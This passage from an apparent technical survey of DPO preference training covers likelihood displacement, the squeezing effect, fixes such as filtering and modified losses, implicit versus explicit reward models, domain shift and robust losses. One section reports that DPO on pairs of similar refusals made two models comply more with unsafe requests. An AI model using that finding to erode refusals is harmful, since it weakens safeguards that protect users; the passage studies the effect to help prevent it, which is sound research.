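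Suppose output vectors have only two components, one for how affirmative a word is and one for how common it is. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, −1) and "Yes" (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2), which points towards affirmative, common words such as "Yes". With s = 0.5, the score of "Never" falls by 2.5, the score of "No" stays the same, and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. A model that began with 85% on "No", 5% on "Never" and 10% on "Yes" ends with 53%, 0.3% and 46%. The loss has fallen as intended, because "No" is now about 200 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model has become almost as likely to agree as to disagree.

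Training also changes the output vectors, which pushes the preferred token's probability up, so displacement is not inevitable. Razin and colleagues derived the balance between these effects for very small training steps, assuming that training can adjust each hidden vector freely. Their theorems describe the direction of change at a given moment, not the whole course of training.

Longer answers add a second source of interference. The model uses the same output vectors at every position, so pushing down the tokens of the rejected answer also lowers the preferred answer wherever the hidden vectors are similar. This leads to the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer, then

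CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

A higher score means the two answers are more similar and predicts more displacement. The exact derivation has a separate coefficient for each pair of positions, but the score sets them all to 1 because they were mostly positive in real models and datasets. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

Razin and colleagues tested the score by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, taking groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and training a model on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and this held for every model. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

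### Models trained only to refuse

This problem can easily appear when training models to refuse, because polite refusals resemble one another. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. The researchers always preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. They then ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

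On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on the test prompts were similar. The models became more compliant even though nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness. Safety training often has the opposite effect, making models refuse more and somewhat less helpful.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair means preferring one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and it shifted probability to answers that complied. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the shift. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate. The rate did not fall when the training data consisted of human-labelled answers from a varied set of models, and the preferred answers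 in that dataset gained probability.

The experiment clearly shows that the failure is possible, and it resembles iterative DPO, which also samples both answers from a model that is already partly aligned. But it covers two fairly small models and a dataset made mostly of ties, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that the effect is universal. It also measures refusal of unsafe requests in general, not resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals.

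### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another explanation, based on the softmax function. When gradient descent pushes a rejected token down with step size η, the score of every other token rises by η times that token's current probability, so the scores of already likely tokens rise most. Suppose the most likely token has 70% of the probability, the preferred token 20%, a third token 9.9% and the rejected token 0.1%. One push on the rejected token with η = 1 changes the first three to about 80%, 14% and 6%. The preferred token loses nearly a third of its probability to the most likely token, even though the rejected token had only 0.1% to redistribute. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely.

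One set of experiments tracked how DPO changed the probability of different answers in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH data or UltraFeedback. Preferred answers, rejected answers, paraphrases of both and unrelated text all failed to become more likely. The probability rose instead for the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. Over eight passes through the data, the average log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63. SFT, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answers directly, raised their log-probability by less, from −130 to −90. DPO had therefore made the text the model already tended to write even more likely, which may explain why long DPO runs sometimes produce repetitive text.

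Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone cannot account for displacement. DPO also pushes the preferred token up, which lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability. If both answers are single tokens and the hidden vector is fixed, this exactly cancels the effect on the remaining tokens of pushing the rejected token down. The preferred token's score rises by η, the rejected token's falls by η, and the other scores stay the same, so the preferred token must become more likely. In longer answers, the two pushes act after different preceding words and may not cancel, so squeezing can still contribute. Ren and Sutherland themselves expect the effect to be more complicated when both pushes act together.

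The two explanations suggest different precautions. Squeezing is worst when the model would hardly ever write the rejected answers, as is typical of data from other models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that on-policy data weaken it. For models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. However, the refusal experiment used on-policy data, and two samples from one cautious model are likely to be similar. On-policy data can therefore reduce squeezing but introduce the problem caused by similar answers.

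Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. The remedy makes sense when both answers are reasonable, but for safety data it would mean first teaching the model to write the harmful answers.

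### When displacement is harmless

Most prompts have many good answers, so a preferred answer may lose some probability without harm. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current model. An answer whose implied chance is too high should therefore become less likely, even if it won its comparison in the dataset.

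Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether keeping preferred answers likely makes a model better. They trained versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with six settings each. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other leading models. Higher probability for the preferred answers did not reliably bring more wins. Win rates tended to rise and then fall as that probability increased, and a quadratic curve fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. Models that gave preferred answers a high probability recalled facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower probability produced more varied answers and did better on new prompts.

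Shi and colleagues also identify two signs that displacement has gone too far. The first is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. This entropy rises at first as the preferred tokens become less dominant, but a later fall suggests that probability has concentrated on other tokens. The second sign is a decline in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the text more random and can cause the model to switch languages.

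These results cover larger models than the refusal experiment, but they concern general quality as scored by one reward model, so they do not imply that displacement is harmless for refusals. Mathematics is another exception. Razin and colleagues point out that when only a few answers are correct, nearly any displacement leads to a wrong one. They also accept that DPO's success at general instruction-following suggests displacement is often benign for that task.

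### Removing similar pairs

If similar answers cause the damage, the simplest fix is to leave out the pairs that contain them. Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment using only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores. They adjusted the scores for length because unadjusted scores tend to be higher when the rejected answer is the longer one. The remaining pairs mostly set a refusal against a non-refusal, and training on them raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

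Filtering removes the cause and requires no change to the loss function. But it discards at least 85% of the data in this experiment, which wastes a lot of human work if people made the comparisons. The researchers did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction-following, where a model may learn useful distinctions of style or accuracy from similar pairs. Because the score depends on the model's hidden vectors, a ranking computed before training may also become less accurate as those vectors change.

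Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to keep the information that filtering loses. Their method, ComPO, trains normally on clear pairs but separately handles pairs whose two answers have similar likelihoods under the reference model. For these pairs, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then moves the model in a direction that combines the results. A change that makes both answers less likely no longer counts as progress, even if it widens the margin between them. They report higher length-controlled win rates than existing methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, though win rates do not show whether the method would have protected refusals.

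### Keeping the preferred answer likely

The most widely used repair adds an imitation term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(w|x)

The coefficient λ sets how strongly the model must keep the preferred answer likely. Shi and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron used such an imitation term. They also describe DPO-Positive, which instead adds a penalty meant to stop the preferred answer from falling below its probability under the reference model. In the opening example, the penalty would apply if the preferred answer's probability were 0.01 but not if it were 0.03. The imitation term also has a theoretical justification as a form of pessimism, which treats answers poorly covered by the data as worse than their estimated reward.

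In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term to the loss prevented the drop in the preferred answers' probability but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also used such a term and reports that preferred answers lost little probability, but it did not test training without the term.

Keeping the preferred answer's probability from falling does not control where the rest of the probability goes. If the preferred answer in the example stays at 0.02 and the rejected one falls to 0.0067, the DPO loss is again 0.608, and 3.3% of the probability still moves to answers nobody judged. The term also makes the model imitate every preferred answer, including those preferred only because the alternative was worse. Setting λ too high could bring back the weaknesses of SFT. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025)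 suggests that pushing down rejected answers may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT, so a fix that outweighs this effect could lose some of the benefit.

### Changing the penalty inside the loss

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO derives its loss. If t is the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), each answer contributes t log t to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. Summed over all possible answers, the penalty is lowest when every t equals 1. But they proved that the same DPO loss follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. For a single answer, t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so making the answers in the dataset less likely than under the reference model can reduce this restricted penalty. If at least one answer outside the dataset has as high a reward as any inside it, the best solution to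 the restricted problem gives each answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

SquaredPO replaces t log t with (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1, where t is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. In the loss, this amounts to dividing β by t separately for each answer. When a preferred answer falls to half its reference probability, its β doubles, and any further fall raises the loss more.

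The researchers compared the two losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct and the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the win rates against the model before preference training:

| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but with a win rate of about 51%, it barely improved on the starting model. Preferred answers still lost probability, though less than under DPO, and only 4.2% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling through the next three. After a single pass, the two methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, which may have limited its performance.

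Pipano and colleagues proved that moving the minimum to at least 1 is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. In the opening example, with β = 0.1, SquaredPO's loss is 0.44 when the preferred and rejected answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and 0.06 when they have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0033. The new loss distinguishes between the two outcomes, but it is lower for the one with displacement because suppressing the rejected answer reduces the loss so much.

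Other changes to the loss may not improve general performance either. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites Li's 2026 comparison of 20 DPO variants, none of which outperformed the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

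## How well preference-trained models hold up under distribution shift

A preference dataset records some people's prompts, some models' answers and some annotators' choices. Distribution shift is any difference between those records and the conditions in which people later use the model. *TPO* (2026) points out that the DPO loss does not explicitly account for such differences.

### Four kinds of shift

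A comparison comes about in steps. A person from some group of users has a prompt, one or more models answer it, and the person picks an answer. The probability of obtaining a particular comparison is therefore a product of four factors, where the bar means "given":

P(group) × P(prompt | group) × P(answers | prompt) × P(choice | prompt, answers, group)

Any one of them can change between training and use while the rule behind each of the others stays the same.

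Prompt shift is a change in what people ask. For example, a model that learned to summarise Reddit posts now receives news articles.

Response shift is a change in where the answers come from, such as when developers train a reward model on answers written by last year's models and then use it to score a newer model's answers to the same questions. It can occur even if users never change, because training moves a model's answers away from those in the dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, warns that DPO's performance can suffer significantly when the model's outputs differ from the preference data.

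Preference shift is a change in how the same answers to the same prompt are judged. For example, customers who liked thorough replies from a support assistant may come to prefer short ones. *TPO* also counts noisy labels and disagreement within a group as preference shift.

Group shift is a change in the mix of people. Suppose engineers supply 80% of the comparisons and cooks 20%. Engineers prefer a technical answer to a plain one 90% of the time, and cooks do 30% of the time. Technical answers then win 78% of the comparisons in the dataset. If cooks make up 80% of the eventual users and each group's preferences stay the same, technical answers should win only 42% of the time, so the majority preference reverses.

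Real cases tend to mix these kinds of shift. Moving from Reddit to news changes the prompts, and readers may also expect something different from a news summary. A later section covers losses designed to withstand such shifts, including the one *TPO* proposes for group, prompt and preference shift together.

### Ranking answers and writing them

DPO can generalise in two senses: the implicit reward can still pick the better of two existing answers, and the model can still write good answers itself. One does not guarantee the other, since in the scaling study of over-optimisation, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy did not predict the model's win rate.

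*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of a model that could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones but not generate them. The researchers trained a 1B Pythia model on descriptions of graphs, each a set of points joined by lines. The preferred answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected answer was a route that didn't. Checking such a cycle is much easier than finding one. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the model generated no correct cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

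Ranking matters in its own right when developers use the implicit reward as a judge, for instance to label new pairs in iterative DPO.

### The implicit reward against an explicit reward model

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward with the separate, explicit reward model that RLHF uses, which is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score. The researchers trained both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from the same models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B), and measured their ranking accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

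They first trained on one of three datasets and tested on five others, which mixes several kinds of shift. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, at 76.7% and 76.6%. On the other datasets, the implicit reward scored 63.5% and the explicit one 66.3%. The explicit reward was ahead in all nine combinations, by 1 to 5 points, but this gap is small compared with the 10 to 13 points that both lost on new data.

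Two further tests with Gemma 2B each isolated one kind of shift. For prompt shift, the researchers trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on comparisons of news summaries labelled by the same annotators. For response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its prompts with new answers from Llama 3 8B, before and after iterative DPO. GPT-4 labelled these answers by the same procedure as the originals. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one under both shifts.

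There are exceptions on individual datasets. When Gemma 2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, its implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the explicit one on two other chat datasets. But when the training data came from Anthropic's HH dialogues, the implicit reward was about 5 points less accurate on the same kind of chat data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward falls furthest behind when prompts and answers both change a lot.

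They then tested whether the difference affects training. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO, followed by two rounds of iterative DPO. In each round the model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst as the new pair. With the explicit reward model as judge, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9%. With the implicit reward it rose only to 11.1%. A model can therefore improve by judging its own answers, but in this experiment a separate judge produced almost four times the gain. The experiment used only one small model, and its win rates against GPT-4 were low throughout.

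### Why changes of wording mislead the implicit reward

The result is puzzling because the two kinds of reward model can share the same starting model, data and loss, and differ only in how they turn the network's internal state into a score.

One proposed explanation is that DPO has the harder job. Raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability, so the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues proved that this reasoning is wrong. For an implicit reward to place every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct answers need not rise by more than a factor of

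exp( δ / β )

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, that factor is 7.4. If the reference model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer, the trained model can identify every correct answer but still produce one less than eight times in a billion attempts. This is consistent with the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, where the implicit reward ranked answers slightly more accurately than an explicit reward model, which scored 98.0%.

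The explanation they favour concerns the individual tokens of an answer. An explicit reward model scores the hidden vector h at the end of the answer. Suppose the network's hidden vectors stay fixed and training adjusts only the final layer. One training step on a pair then changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h_new · ( h_w − h_l )

The score goes up if the new answer's hidden vector is more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. Hidden vectors capture much of a text's meaning, so the score can go up even if the new answer shares no words with the preferred one.

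The implicit reward depends on the probability of each particular token. For example, a model might answer a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 15% and "Nope" 5%. A DPO step on a pair where "Yes" is preferred to "No" raises the score of "Yes" by, say, 0.5 and lowers that of "No" by 0.5. After the softmax, "Yes" has 65%, "Sure" 24%, "No" 7% and "Nope" 4%. Training has made "Sure" less likely, although it means the same as "Yes". "Sure" and "Nope" have each lost about a fifth of their probability, so their implicit rewards have fallen equally and the model has not learned which of them is better.

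Razin and colleagues proved this for the general case of one-token answers and fixed hidden vectors. However long training lasts, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, whereas an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden vectors are well organised. These assumptions are strong, and the earlier analysis of displacement assumed nearly the opposite about hidden vectors, letting training adjust each one freely. The experiments therefore matter more, because they trained all the parameters.

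In the simplest experiment, models had to agree with statements. The researchers wrote four preferred answers expressing agreement and four rejected ones expressing disagreement, and trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, which means they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. In longer answers, training can lower the probability of a word that would fit in the same place as the preferred one, so a paraphrase that uses that word may lose reward as the original gains it.

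The effect was smaller on ordinary datasets but still visible. The table gives average ranking accuracy across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases and translations, and RewardMATH is a collection of solutions to maths problems.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
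| UltraFeedback | The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another maths benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than explicit reward models when the wording changed, but equally well or better when the subject changed. In the most striking case, implicit reward models trained on one set of maths solutions ranked another set no better than chance, while explicit reward models ranked it almost perfectly. Razin and colleagues also removed the reference model from the implicit reward and trained explicit reward models on the hidden vector at every token. Neither change accounted for the difference.

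Their results and those of Lin and colleagues conflict in two places. Lin and colleagues found no difference on held-out pairs from the training dataset, whereas the table shows a difference of 10 points on UltraFeedback. On reasoning questions (maths and code), Lin and colleagues' Gemma 2B scored 83.0% with an explicit reward and 71.7% with an implicit one after training on UltraFeedback, the reverse of the order in the table. Differences in the models and training settings may explain these conflicts. Both a mechanism and experiments support the finding that the implicit reward is weak on new wording, but the effect of a new subject is still unsettled.

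### From Reddit to news

Ranking accuracy does not show whether a DPO model still writes well on unfamiliar prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this directly in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* by training models on one domain, the source, and judging their answers in another, the target. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B so that no earlier preference training could influence the result.

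One task was summarising, with human comparisons of Reddit summaries as the source data and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as the target. The other was answering questions, with a Reddit forum for engineers as the source and one for cooks as the target. After SFT, the researchers applied DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO or GRPO. The two online methods, PPO and GRPO, used a reward model trained on the source comparisons. GPT-5-nano then judged each model's win rate against human-written answers.

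These are the results for Llama when all training data came from Reddit:

| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 44.97% | 15.96% |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% |

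Karouzos and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the source win rate minus the target win rate. The gap is 31.8 points for DPO, 3.8 for GRPO and −15.4 for PPO. They conclude that offline alignment does best in its own domain but "fails to transfer".

The news results do not support this conclusion for DPO. All three methods scored between 58% and 60% on news, and the study gives no error bars to show whether such a small difference is meaningful. DPO's gap between Reddit and news is large because its Reddit score is 27 points higher than GRPO's. Compared with SFT, DPO gained 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so almost three-quarters of the improvement carried over. GRPO gained 23 points on news but only 3 on Reddit, which is surprising because it was trained on Reddit posts.

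The gap also depends on factors other than preference training. The pretrained Llama already had a gap of 29 points, almost as large as DPO's. The two win rates are measured against different baselines, a Reddit summary and a newspaper's highlights, and one may be easier to beat. A model can also reduce its gap by getting worse on the domain it was trained on. PPO scored 15 points lower than SFT on Reddit, and in a later version of the paper Karouzos and colleagues attribute its negative gap partly to forgetting caused by unstable training.

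Their conclusion fits some of the other results better. On news, KTO scored 7 to 9 points below DPO and the online methods. ORPO gave no useful improvement over SFT in either domain. DPO applied directly to the pretrained model scored 85.2% on Reddit and 38.3% on news. These scores were 5 and 20 points lower than those of DPO after SFT, so a test on Reddit posts alone would have missed most of the loss.

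The training settings make any ranking of the methods somewhat less certain. The first version of the paper lists DPO's learning rate as 1e-6 and the later version lists it as 1e-5, but the scores are the same in both. If the higher rate is correct, DPO took much larger steps in training than GRPO and PPO, which may explain some of its lead on Reddit.

### The other model and the other task

The large gap appears only with Llama and summaries. The next table gives only win rates on the target domain, and all training data again comes from the source domain.

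| Training | Llama, news | Olmo, news | Llama, cooking | Olmo, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 39.1% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| SFT | 36.1% | 39.0% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.1% | 41.7% | 61.5% | 57.5% |
| SFT, then KTO | 51.1% | 39.6% | 59.0% | 58.6% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 35.3% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 58.8% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| SFT, then PPO | 59.7% | 41.7% | 58.1% | 58.2% |

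DPO was slightly below GRPO in every column, by about 1 point at most. ORPO was the weakest method for Llama on news and by far the strongest for Olmo, so results from one base model don't reliably predict results for another.

A small gap can also reflect a lack of improvement from training rather than robustness. Olmo's gap on summaries after DPO was −1 point, but DPO had not helped on Reddit, where the win rate was 40.7%, compared with 43.1% for SFT. Similarly, Llama's cooking answers were about as good before training as after it.

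All five methods made Olmo's cooking answers worse than they were after SFT, by 6 to 7 points for four of the methods and 16 for ORPO. This decline is not visible from the gaps alone, which were between 2.7 and 5.3 points and look harmless. Online training did not prevent it, as GRPO and PPO lost about as much as DPO.

A developer choosing a method for a new domain should therefore compare target scores from a common starting point. By that measure, DPO did about as well as the online methods in these tests. It can also generalise better than SFT. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compares the two in vision-language models, using equal amounts of data and reasoning tasks that require a particular answer format. DPO learned the trained format more slowly but did better when the test required a different one, and DPO with an added SFT loss did best. A change of format is a fairly mild shift, but the finding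 agrees with Llama's 22-point gain on news.

### Adapting to the target domain

Developers often have prompts and ordinary answers from the target domain but no comparisons. The simplest way to use this data is to add it to the SFT stage. SFT on both Reddit and news summaries raised Llama's news score from 36.1% to 57.3%. From that starting point, DPO on the Reddit comparisons raised the score to 68.5%, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 58.1% for PPO. With Olmo, the scores were 66.9% for DPO, 55.9% for GRPO and 42.9% for PPO. Despite gaps of about 20 points, these DPO runs produced the best news summaries of any method that did not use synthetic data.

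The order of training also affects performance. When Llama went straight from SFT on news to DPO on Reddit comparisons, it scored 56.8% on news. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit between the two stages raised this to 65.6%. The researchers suggest that the extra round brings the model back to the source data before DPO.

The alternative is pseudo-labelling, in which a stronger model supplies the missing preferences. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three answers to each target prompt, and the researchers marked each as preferred over the human-written answer in the dataset. As with the strong-against-weak pairs for Olmo 3, no judge compared the two answers before training. The researchers then used these synthetic data for both SFT and preference training.

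Pseudo-labelling produced the highest news scores. Llama reached 83.4% with SFT alone, 78.5% with DPO added and 80.2% with GRPO added. Most of the benefit evidently came from imitating the stronger model, since DPO lowered Llama's score by 5 points and raised Olmo's by only 2. A tenth of the synthetic data worked almost as well, with 83.7% for SFT and 77.1% for DPO, so the method need not be expensive.

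Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher write summaries of Reddit posts, to separate the effect of the teacher's quality from that of the domain. The model trained with DPO on these summaries scored 62.9% on news, compared with 58.1% when trained on the original Reddit data and 78.5% when trained on the teacher's news summaries. They conclude that matching the domain accounts for most of the benefit.

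However, the Reddit scores suggest that matching the domain is not the main factor. On Reddit posts, SFT on the teacher's news summaries gave a win rate of 95.7%, whereas SFT on the teacher's Reddit summaries gave 72.4%. The news examples must have helped for some additional reason, which the experiment does not identify.

Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries monotonous. The researchers had Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, with identical summaries scoring 0. SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46 and DPO on Reddit data 0.24, but DPO on pseudo-labels scored only 0.07. GRPO and PPO on pseudo-labels scored 0.25 and 0.22. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed a stock pattern beginning "The article discusses", close to the teacher's rate, compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The pattern appeared in summaries of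 articles on subjects as different as food fads, a Greek island and football.

### What the judge misses

The judge, GPT-5-nano, did not penalise this sameness, because it saw one summary at a time and each was fluent. It also favoured the teacher from the outset, preferring the teacher's summary to the human one in 96.5% of the news cases in a sample of 200 synthetic pairs. Pseudo-labelled training teaches a model to write like the teacher and unlike the human reference, and the same judge then decides whether the model's answer beats a human reference. A win rate of 83% is therefore good evidence that the model learned to imitate the teacher, but weaker evidence that newspaper readers would prefer the result.

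On the cooking questions, the standard judge did not detect when answers were in the wrong style. One cook asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The model trained on engineering questions answered that the vegetables soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or catch fire. The model with some cooking data in its SFT stage talked about stock and gravy. Both answers are reasonable, and the judge often rates such answers equally helpful, but a cook would probably prefer the second.

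The researchers therefore repeated the test with a prompt that told the judge to expect a professional culinary voice. Llama's score after SFT and DPO on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while its score with pseudo-labels rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The judge is therefore part of the reason this task showed almost no gap. The size of the correction is less certain, because the new prompt also told the judge to look for engineering jargon, which made it likely to mark down models trained on engineering data.

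Three volunteers per forum also compared answers for 60 questions each. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 80% of the time, and the volunteers agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another volunteer, but the volunteers agreed with one another only modestly more often than they would by chance. They didn't need to know anything about cooking or engineering, so they were poorly placed to notice an answer in the wrong style. The researchers didn't compare the judge with volunteers on the news summaries, which produced the 32-point gap.

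## Training losses built to withstand shifted or wrong preference data

Developers who know that a model will have to summarise news can collect news articles. Often they don't know how its use will differ from the training data, or which of the recorded preferences are wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way to train under this kind of uncertainty. It replaces the average loss on the dataset with the average loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a distance ρ of the training data:

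minimise over π the maximum, over all P in the ambiguity set, of the average loss under P

In effect, the model is trained against an adversary who picks the distribution on which it currently does worst. The radius ρ limits how far that distribution can be from the original data. At ρ = 0 the adversary can pick only the original distribution, so the method is ordinary DPO. A larger radius guards against bigger shifts, but the model is then also trained for many shifts that will never happen, and it usually performs worse on the original data as a result.

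The methods differ mainly in what the adversary may change. In the formulas below, m is the margin of a pair and φ(m) = −log σ(m) is its DPO loss.

### Whole examples

The broadest approach lets the adversary change any part of an example, whether the prompt, the answers or the label. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such methods, which measure distance in different ways.

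KLDPO uses the KL divergence. A distribution at a finite KL divergence from the dataset cannot contain anything that is not in the dataset, so the adversary can only change how much each example counts. The worst weights are

weight of pair i ∝ exp( loss of pair i / τ )

and training minimises the weighted loss. The temperature τ stands in for the radius, with a smaller τ allowing more extreme weights.

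WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The adversary may therefore also replace an example with a similar one that nobody collected. Searching over all such replacements is impractical, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation that holds for small radii:

WDPO loss = DPO loss + ρ × √( average of |∇_z loss|² )

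Here ∇_z is the gradient with respect to the example z, not the model's parameters. The extra term penalises a model whose loss would change sharply if its examples changed slightly.

Their guarantees assume a log-linear model, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. They also assume that the data cover those features under every distribution in the ambiguity set. The proven bound on parameter error shrinks as n^(−1/4) for n examples, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for DPO, although a better proof might close this gap.

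In one experiment, GPT-2 learned from preferences that mainly rewarded text expressing fear, and the evaluation then gradually shifted towards rewarding anger. DPO's performance fell as the evaluation moved away from the training preferences, while that of WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. A larger experiment used Llama models and prompts from HelpSteer2. Each model wrote ten answers per prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM picked the best and worst as a pair. Xu and colleagues then tested the trained models on a public leaderboard of general skills. *TPO* reports DPO results for the same base models and leaderboard, also with ArmoRM as the judge, which allows a rough check on the baseline:

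| Model | Method | Reported in | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MuSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | Xu and colleagues | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | Xu and colleagues | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | *TPO* | 61.5 | 21.4 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | Xu and colleagues | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | Xu and colleagues | 75 | 22 | 36 |
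| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | *TPO* | 75.4 | 19.5 | 38.0 |

At 8B, the DPO run in *TPO* did about as well as KLDPO, though the comparison is inexact because the two papers did not use identical data or training settings. The DPO run that KLDPO beat by a large margin scored 3% in mathematics, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. The leaderboard also measures general skills, not whether a model satisfies people with different preferences.

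The temperatures in the table are very low. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.02 higher than another's gets about 55 times as much weight under the formula. Taken literally, this means that KLDPO at this setting trains almost entirely on the highest-loss pairs.

### Prompts

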